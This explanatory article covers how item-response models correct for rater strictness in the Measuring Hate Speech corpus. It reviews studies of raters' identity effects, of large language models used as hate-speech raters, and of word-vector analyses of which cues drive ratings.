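| Question | Difficulty | Strict rater says yes | Lenient rater says yes |
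|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the group inferior | −0.51 | 91% | 48% |
| Dehumanizes the group | 0.61 | 77% | 23% |
| Is hate speech | 0.86 | 72% | 19% |
| Calls for violence | 2.22 | 40% | 6% |
| Calls for mass killing | 3.11 | 21% | 2% |
| Expected number of yes answers | | 3.0 | 1.0 |

For the first question, the strict rater's log-odds of answering yes are 0.6 + 0.51 + 1.2 = 2.31. This is equivalent to odds of about 10 to 1, or a 91% chance.

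The estimate of a comment's hatefulness is the value at which the expected number of yes answers matches the actual number. If both raters had a severity of 0, three yes answers would give an estimate of 1.8 and one yes answer would give −0.6. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, scores above 0.5 are approximately hate speech, and scores from −1 to 0.5 are neutral or ambiguous, so these estimates would put the comment in different classes. Adding each rater's severity gives 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 and −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6, so the corrected estimates agree.

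The model can distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to see many hateful comments only if raters judge some of the same comments. Each person therefore rated 20 new comments and six from a reference set of 70, chosen to represent different levels of hatefulness. Kennedy and colleagues report that 500 to 1,200 people rated each reference comment. They also planned for four people to rate each new comment, which gives more raters comments in common.

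This design does not require raters to agree. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was below 0.5 for all ten questions in their original form. But a constant difference between two raters lowers alpha without making the corrected score less accurate. Inconsistent answers are still a problem, because no severity value can account for them.

Ordinary comments also have fewer ratings than expected from the design. In the public release, from which the team removed unreliable raters, 7,912 people gave 135,556 ratings to 39,565 comments. If each person's six reference comments are included, the other comments have only about 2.2 ratings each. In the example, five answers from one rater would leave a standard error of more than 1. Ten questions with more possible answers reduce that error, but it remains large enough to matter for comments near the 0.5 cut-off.

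### What the correction leaves alone

A single severity value can't describe a rater who is strict about only one group. Suppose someone has a severity of −1 for comments about Muslims and 1 for all other comments, and rates equal numbers of each. The estimated severity will be about 0, so the correction will do almost nothing. This rater's answers will still make comments about Muslims seem too hateful and other comments too mild.

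The correction also does not remove judgements that all the raters share. The model's probabilities would stay the same if every comment's hatefulness and every rater's severity rose by the same amount, so the ratings can show that one rater is stricter than another, but not that all of them are too strict. For example, the rating page underlined known slurs and displayed a warning that each might be a slur against a particular group. If this led people to rate reclaimed slurs as more hateful, it could have affected every rater, and the effect would not appear in their severity values.

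A large majority of raters can cause a similar error. If 80% of them scored attacks on one group 0.5 too low, the average score for those comments would fall by about 0.4, making the comments seem less hateful than they are.

Removing unreliable raters may hide some of these patterns. Kennedy and colleagues excluded people whose answers were much more or much less random than the model predicted. This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but the answers of someone who consistently judges comments about one group differently can also look random under a model that gives each person only one severity. Comparing exclusion rates across demographic groups would help show whether this happened.

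### Raters and comments about their own group

The usual remedy is to let each rater's severity vary with the group the comment is about. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tried three ways to do this in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*.

In the first, they fitted one model to 19,686 ratings of comments about Black people and another to 7,333 ratings of comments about white people. They then compared the two severity values for each of 4,276 raters. A positive difference means that the rater was relatively more inclined to see hatefulness in comments about Black people. The median difference was 0.35 for Black raters (an odds factor of 1.42) and −0.03 for white raters (a factor of 0.97). Both groups included people with large differences in each direction.

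The meaningful result is the difference of 0.38 between the two groups of raters, which corresponds to odds about 1.5 times as high. The value near 0 for white raters doesn't show that they treated the two kinds of comments equally, because each model measures severity only relative to the other raters. White raters were the large majority, so their typical value would be close to 0 in both models even if they shared a strong leaning.

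The second method added a separate adjustment for each rater and each group in the comments. Its results correlated with those of the first method at 0.77. Most of the individual adjustments were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because each person rated only 26 comments.

The third method estimated adjustments for whole groups of raters, using 55,603 ratings of comments about any race. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all significantly more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own group. Latino raters showed no clear effect, although the corpus had many of their ratings. (One sentence in the paper calls Black and white raters "more lenient" towards comments about their own group, but the results show the opposite.)

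These findings only partly match those of Suvarna and colleagues, who found that outsiders rated posts about Asian people less harshly than group members did, but posts about Black people more harshly. It would therefore be unsafe to always adjust outsiders' ratings in the same direction.

Separate questions can also reveal differences that a single label would hide. More than 50 people rated a comment claiming that women don't need to be funny to attract men. Women found it significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did. But women and men generally agreed that it was neither violent nor hate speech, so a hate-speech label alone would have shown almost no disagreement.

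### Language models on the human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked large language models the same ten questions. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity from its answers about the 70 reference comments. The last column of the table converts severity into odds relative to a rater whose severity is 0.

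| Model | Severity | Odds of a more hateful answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.2 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.3 times |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.5 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.6 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.7 times |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.1 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.6 times |

All nine models rated text as hateful more readily than the median human rater did. Across a larger set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be closer to the human raters in severity (correlation 0.52). Capability accounts for about 27% of the variation in severity, but it may not be the cause, because the models also differ in age and training.

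The models were more likely than their overall severity predicted to label a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to label it as dehumanizing a group or calling for violence or mass killing. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of human raters labeled it dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the most serious questions more literally but apply the general label to almost any negative language near a group's name.

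The models' answers also depended on the order and grouping of the questions. When the question about mass killing came first and the one about sentiment last, most models became less likely to rate text as hateful. The change was significant for Grok, MiniMax, GPT-OSS and Llama, with odds shifting by factors of 1.31 to 1.84. Asking MiniMax one question at a time had the opposite effect, lowering its severity from −0.40 to −1.03. A severity correction calculated for one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

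To compare groups, Sachdeva and Boudol used 5,990 comments that each had at least four human raters, at least three quarters of whom agreed on one target. They estimated an adjustment for each combination of the nine models and 14 target groups, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were significant.

All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than each model's overall severity as a rater predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. They generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to give lower ratings than predicted, while the less capable ones gave higher ratings. Llama and Grok had the most significant differences between groups.

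A site that used these models as raters could correct for their overall severity and still miss more attacks on gay people than on Muslims. However, the comparison treats the human scores as correct. If the mostly straight human raters had misjudged comments about gay people, a model that rated those comments correctly would appear biased. A test on HateCheck's template sentences would largely avoid this problem.

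Sachdeva and Boudol also built the whole scale from the nine models' answers. It ranked the 5,990 comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. But for dehumanization, violence and mass killing, the five answer options no longer formed a consistent order from mild to severe. Yet on the violence question, the models agreed with each other about the reference comments more closely than human raters did, with an alpha of 0.758 compared with 0.697. High agreement among language models is therefore poor evidence that a question works well.

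### Which cues raise the ratings

Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, used the corpus to study what white raters and raters of colour respond to in comments. They analysed 44,813 records of people rating comments about people of colour. They represented each comment by averaging the vectors of its words, which are lists of numbers that capture how the words are typically used, and tested whether the relationship between these averages and the hate score differed between the two groups.

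The pattern was largely the same for white raters and raters of colour. Slurs, calls for killing and comparisons with vermin were associated with high scores, while praise for artists and thoughtful discussion of race were associated with low ones. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but explained only 1.9% of the variation left unexplained by the rest of the model, or about 0.6% of the total. Words about attacks, disease and accusations of racism appeared more important for white raters, while emotional commentary on race and Spanish-language content appeared more important for raters of colour.

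Ostrowicki and Plisiecki warn against treating these themes as stable facts about either group. When they repeated the analysis with a different set of word vectors, the difference remained about as large but the themes changed. Academic and medical vocabulary replaced the words about attacks on one side, while words about cars, film premieres and consumer technology appeared on the other. Only the Spanish-language theme recurred. They also note that they treated all records as independent, although the same people and comments appear repeatedly, and that dividing people into white and everyone else is crude.

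A more basic problem is that Ostrowicki and Plisiecki analysed the corpus's corrected hate score, which all the raters of a comment share, according to Kennedy and colleagues' description of the data. In that description's example, four people with severities from −0.5 to 1.2 give different answers, but all four records have a score of 1.92. An analysis of that score can't show how white and Black raters judged the same comment differently, only that the two groups' records contain different comments.

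Such a difference could arise by chance or from how comments were selected. The analysis includes only comments tagged as about people of colour, and raters of different races may tag comments differently. Treating hundreds of ratings of one reference comment as independent would then make a small imbalance look highly significant. The paper's reported group sizes, 32,900 and 8,861, also add up to 3,052 fewer than its total. Repeating the analysis with each rater's own answers to the ten questions, which are in the public data, would be a much better test.

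### Ten answers or highlighted words

The corpus has no highlighted words, so it can't show directly which part of a comment a rater reacted to. For the earlier example "Useless refugees arrived yesterday", the answers might show that raters found the comment insulting but not violent, without showing whether they reacted to "useless", "refugees" or both. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki had to infer the important words from patterns across thousands of comments, and most of their results changed with different word vectors.

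The ten answers provide information about harmless comments, which have no highlights in HateXplain. Raters could mark "My refugee neighbours fixed my bike" as respectful and positive, which would distinguish it from a neutral remark about refugee policy. Researchers could then check whether a classifier wrongly flags supportive comments about one group more often than equally supportive comments about another. Matching comments by score would also reduce a problem in HateXplain's bias tests, where toxic posts about one group may be more extreme than those about another. However, the scores retain any error that most raters share, so the matching could still be unfair.

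The answers can also explain a classifier's output, though differently from highlights. Kennedy and colleagues trained one model to predict the ten answers and convert them into a hate score, and another to predict the score directly. Both models' predictions correlated at about 0.84 with the actual scores, so adding the explanation reduced accuracy very little. A moderator could see that the first model predicted people would find a comment dehumanizing, but not which words led to that prediction. The team left tests for bias between groups to later work.

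A future dataset could collect both kinds of information, and Sachdeva and colleagues recommend asking raters to explain their choices in later rounds. Raters could highlight the words behind each answer, so that "useless" counts as evidence of an insult but not of a call for violence. Some people highlight far more than others, as Zaidan and colleagues found with film reviews, and the Rasch model might correct for this by giving each rater a severity value for highlighting. It would not correct for raters who highlight a group's name only when they dislike the group.
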